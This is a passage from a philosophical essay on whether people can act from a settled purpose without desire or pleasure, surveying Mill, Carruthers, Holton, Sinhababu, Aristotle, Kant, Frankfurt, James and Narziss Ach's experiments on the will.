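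A parent who cares directly about her baby is a more reliable caregiver than one who ultimately wants only her own pleasure. The pleasure-seeking parent will look after a crying baby at three in the morning only if she believes that she will feel better for it, while the parent who cares directly doesn't need that belief to be motivated.

The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that selection doesn't always produce the best available design. Garson accepts this, but thinks the argument can still count as evidence. Stich's more serious objection is that the parent's belief might be so entrenched that no evidence could dislodge it. She would then be just as reliable as a parent who cared directly, and selection would not favor either.

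Garson replies that Stich's parent has a more complicated mind. She needs a desire for her own pleasure, an unshakeable belief that her child's welfare will bring it, and a resulting desire for the child's welfare. The other parent needs only the desire for the child's welfare. The extra components give mutations more ways to cause trouble, and even a small difference in reliability could matter over many generations.

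This reply may be weaker than it seems, as some invented numbers illustrate. If each component develops properly in 99% of parents, independently of the others, the direct design works in 99% of them and the hedonistic design in about 97%. But the components may not be equally reliable. People need a desire for pleasure and freedom from pain for many other purposes, so selection may have made that desire almost infallible. If it develops in 99.9% of parents and the entrenched belief in 99.5%, and the desire to care for the child follows automatically, the hedonistic design works in about 99.4% of parents, which is better than the direct design. Since nobody knows the real figures, counting components isn't a good way to decide between the designs. Garson calls the argument strong but defeasible evidence for altruism, which seems to overstate its strength.

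Garson also denies that the argument can easily be used against his own reinforcement hedonism, which holds that parents may love their children directly but that only pleasure sustains this love. That view and its rivals differ about the mechanism that preserves desires, so nobody can assume that they require the same amount of energy.

Mill valued a settled will because other people can rely on it, and Sober and Wilson give much the same reason for direct concern. But Sober and Wilson compare only two kinds of ultimate desire, so their argument doesn't show whether a parent who gets up for the third time in a night does so from desire or because she made up her mind long ago.

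### Desire as pleasure in what we imagine

Philosophers who now connect desire most closely with pleasure accept that people want many things besides pleasure. Declan Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, proposes that to desire something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure in it when you imagine it or displeasure when you imagine not getting it. The more pleasure you are disposed to feel, the stronger the desire, much as in Mill's rule, which Smithies quotes.

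Many philosophers explain pleasure in terms of desire, rather than the reverse. On one such view, to be pleased about something is to want it while believing that you have it. Smithies replies with the case of Barbara, who is watching a sport she once loved but has become depressed without realizing it. She wants to keep watching, and asks the bartender not to change the channel, but she feels nothing. Carruthers makes a similar objection to the idea that enjoying an experience is wanting it to continue. People are often pleased to finish a tedious job without wanting more of it.

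Smithies refers to imagination because some desires vanish when people learn whether they will get what they want. Someone might long to see a match only while she is unsure whether she will have the chance. She would take no pleasure in learning that she was going to see it, but she enjoys imagining it now.

One of his main arguments concerns reasons for action and uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees. The man is just disposed to turn radios on, and doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else.

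1. If you desire something for its own sake, you have some reason to pursue it.
2. The radio man's disposition gives him no reason to turn on radios.
3. So his disposition is not a desire.
4. If he took pleasure in the thought of turning on radios, he would have some reason to do it.
5. So pleasure in the thought is what his disposition lacks, and what makes something a desire.

As Smithies acknowledges, some philosophers reject the first premise and deny that desires provide reasons. The last step is also doubtful, because something else might supply what is missing. Quinn himself thought the man needed to believe that turning on radios led to something good. Smithies answers that children and animals can act reasonably on their desires without any such belief. This is a good reason to think that a belief about value isn't always necessary, but such a belief might still sometimes be enough.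 The campaigner takes no pleasure in thinking about the river, but unlike the man who compulsively turns on radios, she believes that her cause matters, and her actions make sense to her.

### Choosing by how the options feel

Carruthers's theory is mainly about decisions. Drawing on research into emotion, he says that when someone sees, remembers or imagines something that matters to them, the brain first appraises it, often unconsciously. The appraisal has several effects, including changes in the body, an urge to act in a particular way, and valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of the experience. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) gives the example of waking up sick after eating a chicken salad. For weeks afterwards you may be unable to bear the thought of chicken. The thought itself has become unpleasant, so you don't need to work out that eating chicken would be unpleasant.

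His case that such feelings concern the world, and not just our own experiences, is roughly this:

1. In intuitive decisions, people imagine the options and generally choose the one with the best valence.
2. Valence has this role because it carries information about what is good or bad for the organism.
3. If a mental state has its role because it carries information about something, it represents that thing.
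4. So valence represents the imagined options as good or bad.
5. So people who choose in this way are choosing what seems good to them, which need not be their own future pleasure.

The theory thus leaves room for altruism and duty. A person can imagine a stranger being rescued, find that it seems good, and choose it without thinking about how they will feel afterwards. Moral beliefs can also affect how things feel. Carruthers cites a study in which people enjoyed a wine more because they expected it to taste good. Sidgwick had similarly suggested that conscientious people may take pleasure in an action *because* they judge it to be right.

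The first premise is modest because it covers only intuitive decisions. But Carruthers (2025), in *Decision-Making and Goals*, makes the much more controversial claim that valence is the common currency of *all* decision-making. If so, even someone who reasons explicitly from a principle must find the right option more pleasant, or less unpleasant, before choosing it.

The second and third premises also have an odd consequence. Carruthers thinks valence represents adaptive value, though people don't think of it in those terms. Suppose a revolutionary is about to die for strangers, and their freedom seems good to him. If adaptive value means what would help his genes survive, this feeling is probably mistaken, much like a fear of harmless spiders. The theory may imply that altruism of this kind depends on an inaccurate feeling.

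### Barlassina's objection

Luca Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, agrees that valence guides choice but denies that it represents things as good or bad. He treats it as a kind of command about the experience itself, with the content "more of me" for a pleasant experience and "less of me" for an unpleasant one. He supports this with cases in which how good something seems does not appear to match how pleasant the experience feels.

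In one case, a hungry woman looks at a cake in a shop window and realizes she left her wallet at home. The cake looks wonderful to her, but her desire for it feels unpleasant. If the feeling came from the desire representing the cake as good, it should be pleasant. Carruthers replies that she makes two appraisals, judging the cake good and being unable to have it bad.

He gives a similar reply about a saint who is proud of saving a village but hates feeling proud, because she thinks she should be humble. He says that what she did seems good to her and her pride seems bad. Barlassina anticipated this reply and objected that she would then have mixed feelings, when she feels no pleasure at all. But Barlassina only stipulates that she feels none, and it isn't obvious that a real person in her position would feel only displeasure.

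Barlassina's best example against Carruthers is a man who wakes up miserable about nothing in particular. Carruthers says that to a depressed person nothing seems good, and that this itself seems bad. That may be true of many depressed people, but it is a complicated explanation of a simple bad mood. Carruthers challenges his opponents to find a case he can't explain this way. But the more freely he can add another appraisal, the less his success in explaining every case supports his view.

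The two also disagree about what people imagine when they choose. Barlassina thinks someone ordering pizza imagines *tasting* it and responds to that imagined experience. As evidence, he cites studies in which people's hunger when choosing influenced what they chose to eat later, as if they were using their present appetite to simulate the future one. Carruthers accepts that people use sensory images but thinks the brain evaluates what the images show, so that someone who imagines a charging bear is responding to the bear.

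Carruthers has two direct arguments against Barlassina. If an unpleasant experience were a command to have less of it, people should look away from a gruesome accident, but many can't stop looking. Carruthers would also expect to find a command in the parts of the brain that plan actions and keep goals active, and he points out that valence mostly involves other parts. The second argument depends on that expectation being right, but together the two arguments give his account an advantage.

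Self-sacrifice is the hardest case for Barlassina, because people can't look forward to experiences they won't be alive to have. He suggests that those who die for a cause identify so closely with their group that they can imagine feeling pleasure through its survival. He cites research finding that people who made extreme sacrifices already felt at one with a group. His explanation may be true of some soldiers and insurgents. But feeling at one with a group is not the same as expecting to enjoy its future, and the explanation doesn't fit someone who dies alone for a principle.

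### After the decision

Smithies discusses a case from the philosopher Fred Feldman that is very similar to Mill's. A follower of Kant does his duty because it is right and honestly says that he gets no pleasure from it. Smithies points out that he may still take pleasure in the *thought* of doing it. But if he doesn't, and the thought of failing to do it doesn't displease him either, Smithies is willing to say that he has no desire to do his duty. He does it because he believes he should. Smithies therefore agrees with Mill that people can act without desire, but he explains it by belief rather than habit. His explanation fits the campaigner's own account of herself better than Mill's does.

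However, she may have a desire she can't feel. On Smithies's theory a desire can be a disposition, and depression or exhaustion can stop a disposition from showing itself, as happened with Barbara. Smithies admits that it is hard to say in general what distinguishes a hidden disposition from one that has gone. Carruthers's theory is even harder to test by introspection, because he thinks pleasure can be unconscious. His example is the brain's response to signals from the gut about sugar and fat. If the campaigner reports feeling no pleasure at the thought of the river, her report is good evidence against a conscious pleasure but not against an unconscious one.

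Barlassina's theory leaves some room for action without pleasure. Carruthers argues that it leads to hedonism, since if valence determines every decision and is always a command about experience, people decide everything in order to have or avoid experiences. But Barlassina doesn't think that valence determines every decision. Someone watching a boring film may go to the kitchen because of a desire for water that feels neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If he were enjoying the film, he would probably stay. The campaigner might likewise go on wanting a clean river without any feeling about it. But a neutral desire gives way easily to something more attractive, and a fixed purpose is supposed not to.

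Carruthers can explain why the campaigner still acts on a decision she made twenty years ago, even though she no longer finds the thought of doing so pleasant, since he doesn't count goals and intentions as desires. A decision produces an intention, which can move a person to act whether or not they find the thought of acting pleasant. Having a goal also changes what people enjoy, because progress towards it feels good and obstacles feel bad. This supports Mill's remark that people often desire a thing because they will it.

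Her difficulty arises if she reconsiders whether to continue. If all decisions are made by comparing valence, she must then compare how another year of meetings feels with how a year of free evenings feels. Her existing goal counts in that comparison, and giving it up may feel bad. But if she finds the thought of stopping more pleasant overall, Carruthers's theory suggests that she will probably stop. How long her purpose lasts would then depend partly on how rarely she reconsiders it.

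## Theories of intention, resolution and virtue

The campaigner's purpose may last because she rarely reconsiders it. The American philosopher Michael Bratman thinks this is normal for anyone who makes plans. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he calls people "planning creatures" who often decide in advance what to do, sometimes choosing between equally attractive options. These decisions then guide them in ways that ordinary desires do not.

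### Settling a question in advance

Bratman regards intentions as a distinct kind of mental state, partly because they have to be consistent with one another. Someone can reasonably want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational to *intend* to do both. This is because people use intentions to coordinate their activities, and a plan that nobody could carry out doesn't help with that.

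Bratman gives a fuller example in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). He intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. That settles whether he will go, but he still has to work out how to get to the airport. He rules out an afternoon limousine because he has planned to meet an old friend then, which leaves a cab and a bus. He compares their speed, convenience and cost, and his ordinary desires help him decide only at this point.

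Intentions also resist reconsideration. Suppose someone arrives at the theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he thought it over, he might decide to go to a piano concert instead. But thinking takes time, and he may have arranged the rest of his evening around the theatre. Bratman argues that it can be reasonable for him to buy the ticket even if he would reasonably have changed his mind on reflection. Nobody can deliberate every time about whether to deliberate, so whether people reconsider usually depends on habit. Bratman thinks these habits are reasonable if they help people satisfy their desires in the long run.

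Mill also explained steadiness by habit, but he meant a habit of willing a particular thing. Bratman's habits concern when to reconsider a decision. Someone with Bratman's kind of habit can stick to a plan she made yesterday and has never acted on.

Bratman's theory explains how the campaigner can get through a week of dull meetings without consulting her feelings about each one, but it doesn't show that she needs no desire at all. Bratman says that people normally stick to an intention unless their relevant beliefs *or desires* change, and losing all desire for a clean river would be such a change. He also assumes that practical rationality is ultimately about satisfying rational desires.

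In a puzzle invented by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon that would make you ill but not kill you. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you have nothing to gain from drinking. Edward McClennen thinks you should drink anyway, because people who follow a policy of sticking to such plans end up richer. Bratman disagrees. He thinks you should reconsider a plan when you would obviously do better to abandon it, unless you have reason to distrust your judgement. He suggests that McClennen's policy may still suit an artificial planner, since its designers can choose whatever works best overall. But he doesn't think a person's settled will has any authority of its own once it plainly conflicts with what they want.

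### Resolutions and temptation

The philosopher Richard Holton gives the will more independence. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), he defines a resolution as an intention that is partly meant to defeat contrary inclinations the person expects to have. For example, someone who wants to work this evening, but knows he will want to do something else more by then, may resolve now to work. He is weak-willed if he unreasonably gives in to the temptation he resolved to resist. But keeping a resolution no matter what can be mere stubbornness. Holton's example is someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and becomes desperately thirsty after one.

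According to Holton, a resolution preserves the force of an earlier desire. It can move a person to act after that desire has gone, even if they now have stronger desires to do something else. Mill thought the will needed habit to do this, but Holton thinks a resolution can do it the first time someone acts on it.

Holton thinks people keep resolutions mainly by refusing to reconsider them. They can remind themselves of what they resolved and why, as long as they don't treat the question as open again. As evidence he cites experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, who told children that they could ring a bell and get one cookie or wait for an adult and get two. Children who could see either reward were much worse at waiting, and Holton thinks this is because seeing the cookies made them reconsider. Some of the successful children quietly repeated what they were waiting for, but mostly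 they distracted themselves by singing, covering their eyes or, in one case, taking a nap.

Temptation may also change people's judgement about what is best. Metapsychology's review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) describes experiments by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller in which children could either have a sweet they liked less straight away or wait for one they preferred. When children thought the two sweets were close in value, those who were especially tempted tended to think less of the one they had preferred. Abigail Bruxvoort's *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) quotes Holton's explanation that the children feel an urge to stop waiting, realize they will probably give in, and change their evaluation of the sweets to avoid the discomfort of acting against it.

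Bruxvoort objects that this makes people bystanders to their own decisions, predicting what they will do when they should be deciding. On her view, a tempting desire is more like a reason that has become too prominent. Someone lying on a comfortable sofa still has good reasons to go to the gym but has lost sight of them. She and Holton therefore agree that temptation affects how people see their reasons, but disagree about how.

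Temptation is a problem for Smithies's suggestion that someone without any desire to do his duty might do it because he believes he should, since he may stop believing it when he is tempted. Holton's solution, which he summarizes in his online *Bibliography*, is for the tempted person not to reconsider what to do or what it would be best to do. Her judgement then stays the same, though it would change if she reconsidered.

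In his book, Holton adds that a resolution includes a second intention, not to let the first be deflected. Alida Liberman, in *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), objects that the second intention is as vulnerable to temptation as the first. If you badly want to watch another episode of a show, you will also be tempted to reconsider your resolution to turn off the television. She proposes that a *desire* not to reconsider the original intention protects it, and that people have this desire because they want to be effective agents. Bruxvoort replies that temptation can weaken this desire too, and that effective agents sometimes give up on a plan.

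Bruxvoort thinks wanting the goal itself helps more. Someone who enjoys running is more likely to finish a marathon than a "couch potato" who signs up on a dare. Bruxvoort is probably right, which suggests that the campaigner would find it easier to persist if she still loved the work. But some couch potatoes do finish, so the example doesn't show that persistence is impossible without desire.

Angela Sun (2023), in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, argues that making a resolution creates a new reason to keep it, much as making a promise does. If so, the campaigner has a reason to continue that doesn't depend on what she now wants. The usual objection is that people could then give themselves a reason to do something foolish simply by resolving to do it. Sun thinks she can answer this objection by comparing resolutions with promises. Even if she is right, people can fail to act on a reason,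 so her argument doesn't show what would move the campaigner to continue.

### Are intentions just desires?

Followers of David Hume think that what moves her must be a desire. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009), Neil Sinhababu holds that every action requires a desire, and that the only other mental state it requires is a belief about how to satisfy that desire. Sinhababu's *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2013) extends this to intentions. A person intends an outcome if three things are true:

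1. She desires the outcome.
2. She believes that a certain situation will arise and that acting in a certain way in it would make the outcome more likely.
3. If she believed that the situation had arrived, the desire and the belief would make her start to act without any further reasoning.

The force of a motivation is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the person thinks acting will raise the chance of satisfying it. Suppose the campaigner's desire for a clean river has a strength of 200, and she thinks going out to test the water will improve the chances by three percentage points. The force is then 200 × 0.03 = 6. If her desire to stay in bed has a strength of 5 and she is certain she can satisfy it, its force is 5, so she gets up. These invented numbers show how the desire for a distant goal can be the stronger motivation even when each step towards it achieves little.

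Sinhababu thinks desires can do everything Bratman attributes to intentions. A desire to go to the library directs a person's attention to ways of getting there, such as the bus. Once she expects to be at the library at noon, she has no reason to plan to be somewhere else. People don't usually reconsider their beliefs without prompting, so it isn't surprising that they don't reconsider their intentions either.

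Sinhababu writes, "Stable intentions are made of stable desires." In his example of an unstable intention, Susie intends to break up with Robert because he steals her money to buy cocaine. She knows exactly how he will plead with her. But when she sees and touches him, her desire for him grows and she changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new. By contrast, the politician Nancy Pelosi kept trying to establish universal health care despite many setbacks. Sinhababu says her desire was stable because it didn't vary with bodily states, as hunger does, or depend so much on vivid images.

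This also gives him another explanation of Mischel's experiments. Perhaps the children who could see the cookies simply wanted them more. We can't tell from the experiments whether a stronger desire overcame the children's resolve directly or by making them reconsider.

A Humean can say that people who keep resolutions do so because they want to be resolute. Holton replies that if the stronger desire simply won, keeping a resolution shouldn't feel like a struggle, but it usually does. He admits that choosing between two attractive options can also feel like a struggle, even without a resolution. His better argument starts from the fact that reformed alcoholics are more likely to relapse when they are tired, anxious or depressed. These states seem to weaken all of a person's resolutions at once, including those to exercise or work hard. It is simpler to suppose that they weaken a single capacity,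 willpower, than that they happen to strengthen every competing desire. Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield, in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, similarly treat resolve as a rational capacity in its own right.

Holton also relied on experiments that seemed to show that willpower runs out. In one, people who had made themselves eat radishes when chocolates were available gave up sooner on a puzzle. This evidence now looks weak, because 23 laboratories jointly tried to reproduce an effect of this kind in 2016 and found almost none.

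*Reflective Efficacy* raises a different objection with the example of Al, who wants to use all the energy on a spaceship but also wants to follow a rule to share it equally. A Humean can describe this as a conflict between two desires, but if the rule matters to Al only because he desires to follow it, it is hard to see why he would experience it as a constraint rather than just another thing he wants.

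Humeans, like hedonists, risk making their theory true by definition. If they infer how strong a desire is from what a person does, then by definition people always act on their strongest desire. Sinhababu can avoid this because he thinks desires also direct attention and become stronger when people vividly imagine or see what they want. If the campaigner kept going although she never thought about the river and felt nothing when she saw photographs of dead fish, that would be evidence against his view.

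Even if Sinhababu is right, psychological hedonism doesn't follow. On his account, Pelosi wanted people to have health care, and his definition of intention doesn't require her to have wanted it for the sake of pleasure. His claim is also limited to human beings. He accepts that an artificial intelligence could have intentions not made of beliefs and desires.

### One resolution over six months

Suppose that in January the campaigner resolves to take a water sample from the river every Sunday at seven until the end of June. She wants to take the polluter to court, and a gap in the record would make her case easier to dispute. At first she looks forward to going. By February she dreads getting up, but she goes. One wet Sunday in March, missing one sample starts to seem unimportant, but she puts the thought aside. In April a flood washes away the path, and she persuades a farmer to let her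 cross his field. By May she is often halfway to the river before she thinks about where she is going. In June the court agrees to use readings from an official monitor, and she stops taking samples.

| Month | Mill's theory of habit | Resolution | Humean theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | She desires a clean river because she finds the idea pleasant, and this produces the will to take samples. | Her desires give her reasons, and her resolution settles what she will do. | Her desire, together with her belief that samples will help, is her intention. |
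| February | The routine is too new to be a habit, so desire must still move her unless an older habit does. | Her resolution can move her even if she now has a stronger desire to stay in bed. | Her desire for a clean river, or to be resolute, is still stronger than her desire to stay in bed. |
| March | Desire or an older habit must outweigh the temptation. | She would change her mind if she reconsidered, so she doesn't reconsider. | The warm bed is more vivid than the river, but her desire for the river still wins. |
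| April | The habit of taking the usual path is no help, so a more general intention must guide her. | Her intention gives her a new problem to solve and rules out solutions that would spoil the record. | Her desire directs her attention to other ways of reaching the river. |
| May | Habit now moves her without desire. | She acts automatically and doesn't need willpower. | Her desire still moves her, though she may not notice it. |
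| June | Habit alone would take her back to the river. | New information gives her a good reason to reconsider. | She no longer believes that samples will help, so her intention disappears. |

Habit is most convincing as an explanation of what she does in May, but it is hard to explain the rest of the example by habit. The plan is new in February, it has to change in April, and she gives it up in June because it no longer serves its purpose. Mill could appeal to an older, more general habit of putting the river first, but that habit would have to play much of the role that intentions play in Bratman's theory, so calling it a habit would explain how she acquired it but not how it works.

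The resolution theory and the Humean theory can both explain all six months. They disagree most clearly about February, when Holton would allow that she acts against her strongest desire and Sinhababu would not. Her failures could help us decide between them. It would support Holton if she missed samples when she was exhausted, broke unrelated resolutions in the same weeks, and remained as interested in the river as ever. It would support Sinhababu if she missed samples only after she had begun to lose interest in the river.

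### What a virtuous person feels

Mill says that people of confirmed virtue act without *thinking* of pleasure, but they may still enjoy what they do. Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, thought that they should. He distinguished the temperate person from someone who is merely self-controlled, or "continent" in older translations. Neither will act against reason for the sake of bodily pleasure, but the self-controlled person has to resist bad desires that the temperate person doesn't have. He also says that nobody would call a person just who didn't enjoy acting justly. The campaigner's wish to stay in bed is hardly a bad desire, but if she takes no pleasure in the work, Aristotle would probably think that something was missing from her character.

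Aristotle says that virtuous people choose virtuous actions for their own sake, and he treats their enjoyment as a sign of their character, so the fact that they enjoy acting well doesn't make him a hedonist. In the tenth book of the Nicomachean Ethics, he compares the pleasure that completes an activity to the bloom on people in the prime of youth. He also says we would care about seeing, remembering, knowing and having the virtues even if they brought us no pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on his ethics explains that good people love the end they pursue because they see it as beautiful. For example, a fair-minded judge may enjoy giving a fair verdict because she cares about fairness.

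Courage is a difficult case for Aristotle because brave people don't enjoy being wounded, and he thinks the prospect of death especially pains someone whose life is happy and virtuous. He compares brave people to boxers, who are glad to win the crown but are hurt by the blows. He concedes that exercising a virtue isn't always pleasant, except insofar as the person achieves the end. So even Aristotle allows that people can act well while feeling mostly pain, at least during a battle.

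Aristotle, like Mill, thought that people become virtuous through practice, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reducing his idea of virtue to habit. For Aristotle, good training changes what people see and enjoy, so that their desires agree with their reason, whereas Mill wanted training to produce a will that would persist even when desire failed.

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant imagines a man who has always liked helping people but is now so overcome by grief that he no longer cares what happens to them. He tears himself out of this numbness and helps them anyway, because it is his duty. Kant says that the man's action has genuine moral worth only now. While the man enjoyed helping, it was hard to tell whether he would have done it without the enjoyment. His grief removes that doubt, so Kant need not mean that enjoyment spoils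 a good action.

Kant's mourner is as steady as Mill's person of confirmed virtue, but Kant explains this steadiness by the man's recognition of a moral law. He thinks this recognition produces a feeling he calls respect, but denies that this feeling is an inclination the man already had. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he also denies that virtue is a mere habit, because someone who did the right thing mechanically would no longer be freely adopting a principle. Later in the book, he remarks that people who often help others eventually come to love them.

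A principle adopted in advance can also protect people from their own excuses. In *We don't torture* (2017), Holton observes that George W. Bush and Barack Obama both said "We don't torture", but Bush meant it as a statement of fact and Obama as a statement of resolve. He argues that moral resolutions help people overcome the rationalizations that temptation produces. An official who reconsidered torture whenever a case seemed urgent might well find a reason to allow it.

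Aristotle would admire the grieving man less than Kant does, because the man's feelings no longer support what he does. That seems harsh if grief or illness has numbed someone whose values haven't changed. But neither philosopher gives a documented case, and Kant himself said nobody can be certain that even one action was done purely from duty, because hidden self-love may always have been at work. Interviews with admired people can at least suggest whether such people are more like Aristotle's description or Kant's.

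### What a person cannot give up

Some purposes seem to survive even when people do reconsider them. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes caring about something from merely wanting it. A want may last only a moment, but people who care about something guide their conduct by it over time and can be hurt if it is harmed. Sometimes they care so much that they can't bring themselves to act otherwise, which Frankfurt calls volitional necessity. His example is Martin Luther, who reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other," though he was physically able to recant. An unwilling addict may also feel unable to act otherwise, but Luther didn't want to be free of what constrained him.

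In a later essay, Frankfurt imagines a mother who concludes that it would be best to give her child up for adoption and decides to do it. When the moment comes, she can't, even though she hasn't changed her mind about what is best. Her resolution gives way to something more settled, her love for the child, which she didn't choose and couldn't end by deciding to.

A hedonist can reply that the mother finds the thought of parting from her child unbearable and acts to escape that feeling. Frankfurt could answer that she finds it unbearable *because* she loves the child. Both explanations fit the story, and the story is imaginary, so it can't show that pleasure and pain play no part. But it suggests another way the campaigner's purpose could last. She might honestly reconsider it, find the thought of stopping more pleasant, and discover that she still couldn't stop. Carruthers would have to say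 either that she hadn't really reopened the decision or that she unknowingly found the thought of stopping worse than the thought of going on.

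## What people report about their own motives

Mill recommended self-observation, which stories about Luther and an imaginary mother cannot replace. The American psychologist William James used self-observation in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) and, unlike Mill, concluded that pleasure and pain are only two of the many things that move people to act.

### Acting on an idea

James's favourite example is getting out of bed on a cold morning. As long as he thought about the warmth of the bed and the cold of the room, he stayed where he was. Then his mind drifted to the day ahead, it occurred to him that he mustn't lie there any longer, and he found that he was up. As far as he could tell, he had neither struggled nor made a decision. He concluded that the thought of an action is enough to produce it unless some other thought gets in the way.

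If that is right, people often need no further incentive to act, so the hedonist is looking for an incentive that needn't exist. James gives many other examples. Nobody smiles for the pleasure of smiling, or blushes to escape the discomfort of not blushing. A man at the dinner table fingers the handle of his knife for no reason. People press a sore tooth just to bring out the pain. A shy man who is invited point-blank to a party can't think of an excuse, so he accepts while cursing himself.

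These examples count against the claim that every action aims at pleasure, but few of them involve a purpose. Neither the man with the knife nor Mill's absent-minded walker has a goal in mind. A hedonist could also say that the shy man accepted to escape an awkward silence.

The psychologist Alexander Bain held that pleasure and pain are the only genuine impulses of the will. He admitted that habits, fixed ideas and sympathy don't fit this rule, but he treated them as departures from the will's proper course. James complained that this was verbal play, which protected hedonism by definition. Mill is open to the same complaint if Millgram reads him correctly.

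### The pleasure of getting something done

James also explains why hedonism seems plausible. Breathing is normally neither pleasant nor unpleasant. It becomes distressing during an asthma attack, and there is great relief when the attack passes, but nobody breathes in order to feel that relief. He thinks all impulses are like this. We feel uneasy when an impulse is blocked and pleased or relieved when we carry it through. He calls this pleasure or relief the pleasure of achievement and distinguishes it from "pursued pleasure", which a person acts in order to get.

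Butler argued that many pleasures depend on an earlier desire. James's argument requires only an impulse that is already under way, so it also covers things that nobody much wanted. He observes that we can be annoyed when someone stops us from doing something unimportant, even if doing it would have given us no noticeable pleasure. So once people have started something, carrying on may be the most pleasant course open to them, even though they didn't start for pleasure.

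James admits, though, that people sometimes pursue the pleasure of achievement. Like Sidgwick's game-player, fox-hunters work themselves up into wanting to catch a fox because they know how good it will feel. People with a dreary duty may be motivated by the thought of how glad they will be when it is over. The campaigner is like them only if such a thought affected her decision, and we can't learn that from her feelings afterwards.

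James argues that people stick to a difficult purpose by controlling their attention. A strong-willed person keeps an unwelcome thought in mind, such as that of a duty, until it brings up related thoughts and finally produces the action. Holton's resolute people also control their attention, but mainly by refusing to reconsider their decision.

James also observes that people who do their duty talk of conquering temptation, but drunkards never talk of conquering their sobriety. When doing the right thing is hard, it *feels* like acting against the stronger pull. This poses a difficulty for Carruthers's view that people choose whichever option feels best overall, although James says only that this is how it seems to the person.

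He had reason to be careful, because he knew people misremember their decisions. Before deciding, they often feel how much effort it would take. The decision may then come easily, but afterwards they remember having made the effort. His best example has a similar weakness. By his account, he gets out of bed during a "lapse of consciousness", so he can't have been watching closely for pleasure at the time.

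### Ach's experiments on the will

The German psychologist Narziss Ach tried to reduce these problems by studying acts that took only a second or two and asking people to describe them immediately afterwards. His *Über die Willenstätigkeit und das Denken* ("On the Activity of the Will and on Thinking", 1905) reports experiments he began in 1900 and carried out in Würzburg and Göttingen. The subjects were Ach himself and eleven others, including the psychologist Oswald Külpe, one of his teachers.

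In one experiment, people decided in advance to add, subtract, multiply or divide. They then saw a card with two digits on it and said a set syllable as soon as the answer came to mind. When the digits were 6 and 2, they thought of 8, 4 or 3, depending on whether they had intended to add, subtract or divide. Since the card was the same each time, the intention must have made the difference.

A simpler version used a single digit, and the observer intended to think of the next or previous one. In 61 of 78 trials, one observer reported that the right digit came to mind with nothing in between, and another reported this in 50 of 83. The second observer sometimes first recalled the instruction, for example as a fragment of the word for "following". Ach then told the observer to intend that the right digit should appear at once. Responses became about 100 to 200 milliseconds faster, though the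 instruction still came to mind occasionally.

Ach concluded that an intention has an after-effect, which he called a determining tendency. It steers a person's later thoughts and responses to fit the meaning of the goal, even when the person isn't thinking about the goal. He added that the name implied nothing about what the tendency consists of. In his view, this also happens over longer periods. Someone who decides to do something at a certain time tomorrow may do it when the time comes without remembering the decision.

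The observers also reported feelings, which depended on what they were trying to do. One who had resolved to divide felt satisfaction when 9 and 3 appeared. Digits that didn't divide evenly could cause surprise and displeasure. The digits 9 and 3 presumably had no appeal of their own, so the satisfaction must have come from having that purpose. This is a small laboratory example of Mill's remark that people often desire a thing because they will it.

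### Purpose against habit

Five years later, Ach tested what happens when an intention conflicts with a habit. In his lecture *On Volition*, Ach (1910) describes how people read series of nonsense syllables aloud repeatedly until each syllable tended to call up the next, so that "dus", for example, might call up "sud". Then he showed them "dus" and asked for a rhyme. The habit interfered, and a response that took 800 milliseconds when people said whatever came to mind could take 2,500 when they had to rhyme.

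Participants who had practised enough sometimes said the learned syllable even though they firmly intended to rhyme. For one person making a moderate effort, the habit became stronger than the intention after between 100 and 120 repetitions. A very great effort could still overcome it. The University of Konstanz's *The work of Narziss Ach* describes the method as a predecessor of modern tests such as the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

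Mill says that a settled purpose is a habit of willing. In Ach's experiment, a newly formed purpose can override a habit built up over dozens of repetitions, which suggests that purposes don't get all their strength from repetition. Ach agreed with Mill that actions which at first need an act of will become automatic with practice, but he added that habitual actions usually become fairly pleasant too. If so, a habit isn't a clear case of acting without pleasure, and Mill would need to point to habits that are no longer pleasant.

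Ach described a strong act of will using his subjects' reports. The body is tense, often with clenched teeth and pressed lips. The person feels effort, has the goal in mind and is aware that "I will". Pleasure isn't part of this description. It usually comes later, if the person succeeds, and is stronger when the obstacles were greater. Ach thought pleasure was one of the main motives for action but not the motive for every action.

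Ach's experiments support Mill's claim that people can carry out a purpose without thinking of pleasure, at least for a few seconds. They provide little evidence about where purposes come from. In his earlier book, Ach explained that he was studying what happens after people form an intention and had not examined in detail how they form it. His subjects may have agreed to help because they enjoyed helping.

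The determining tendency could also support hedonism. If the aim of adding two numbers can guide people who aren't thinking about it, perhaps the aim of feeling better can too. Ach's results therefore make it easier to believe in a fixed purpose that works in the background, but they also make it harder to rule out a hidden pursuit of pleasure.

### When people get their own reasons wrong

One of Ach's subjects got the cause of his own behaviour wrong. Ach hypnotized him and told him that he would later see two cards, each with two digits, and would give the sum of the first pair and the difference of the second. After waking him and chatting for a few minutes, Ach showed him a card with 6 and 2. The subject immediately said 8. When Ach asked why, he said that it was pure chance, and that the number had gone through his head and he had felt a need to say it. He denied having thought of it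 as the sum.

Ach wondered whether the hypnosis had merely made the man forget, so in another session he added the suggestion that the man would be able to describe exactly what he had experienced. Again the right numbers came at once, and the man realized only afterwards that they were a difference and a sum.

This is striking, but it comes from one person, and Ach had partly suggested the explanation to him. While the man was under hypnosis, Ach had told him that he wouldn't think of the instruction and that the right number would come of his own free will. The man's explanation may have been another effect of the suggestion rather than the kind of honest mistake people make every day.

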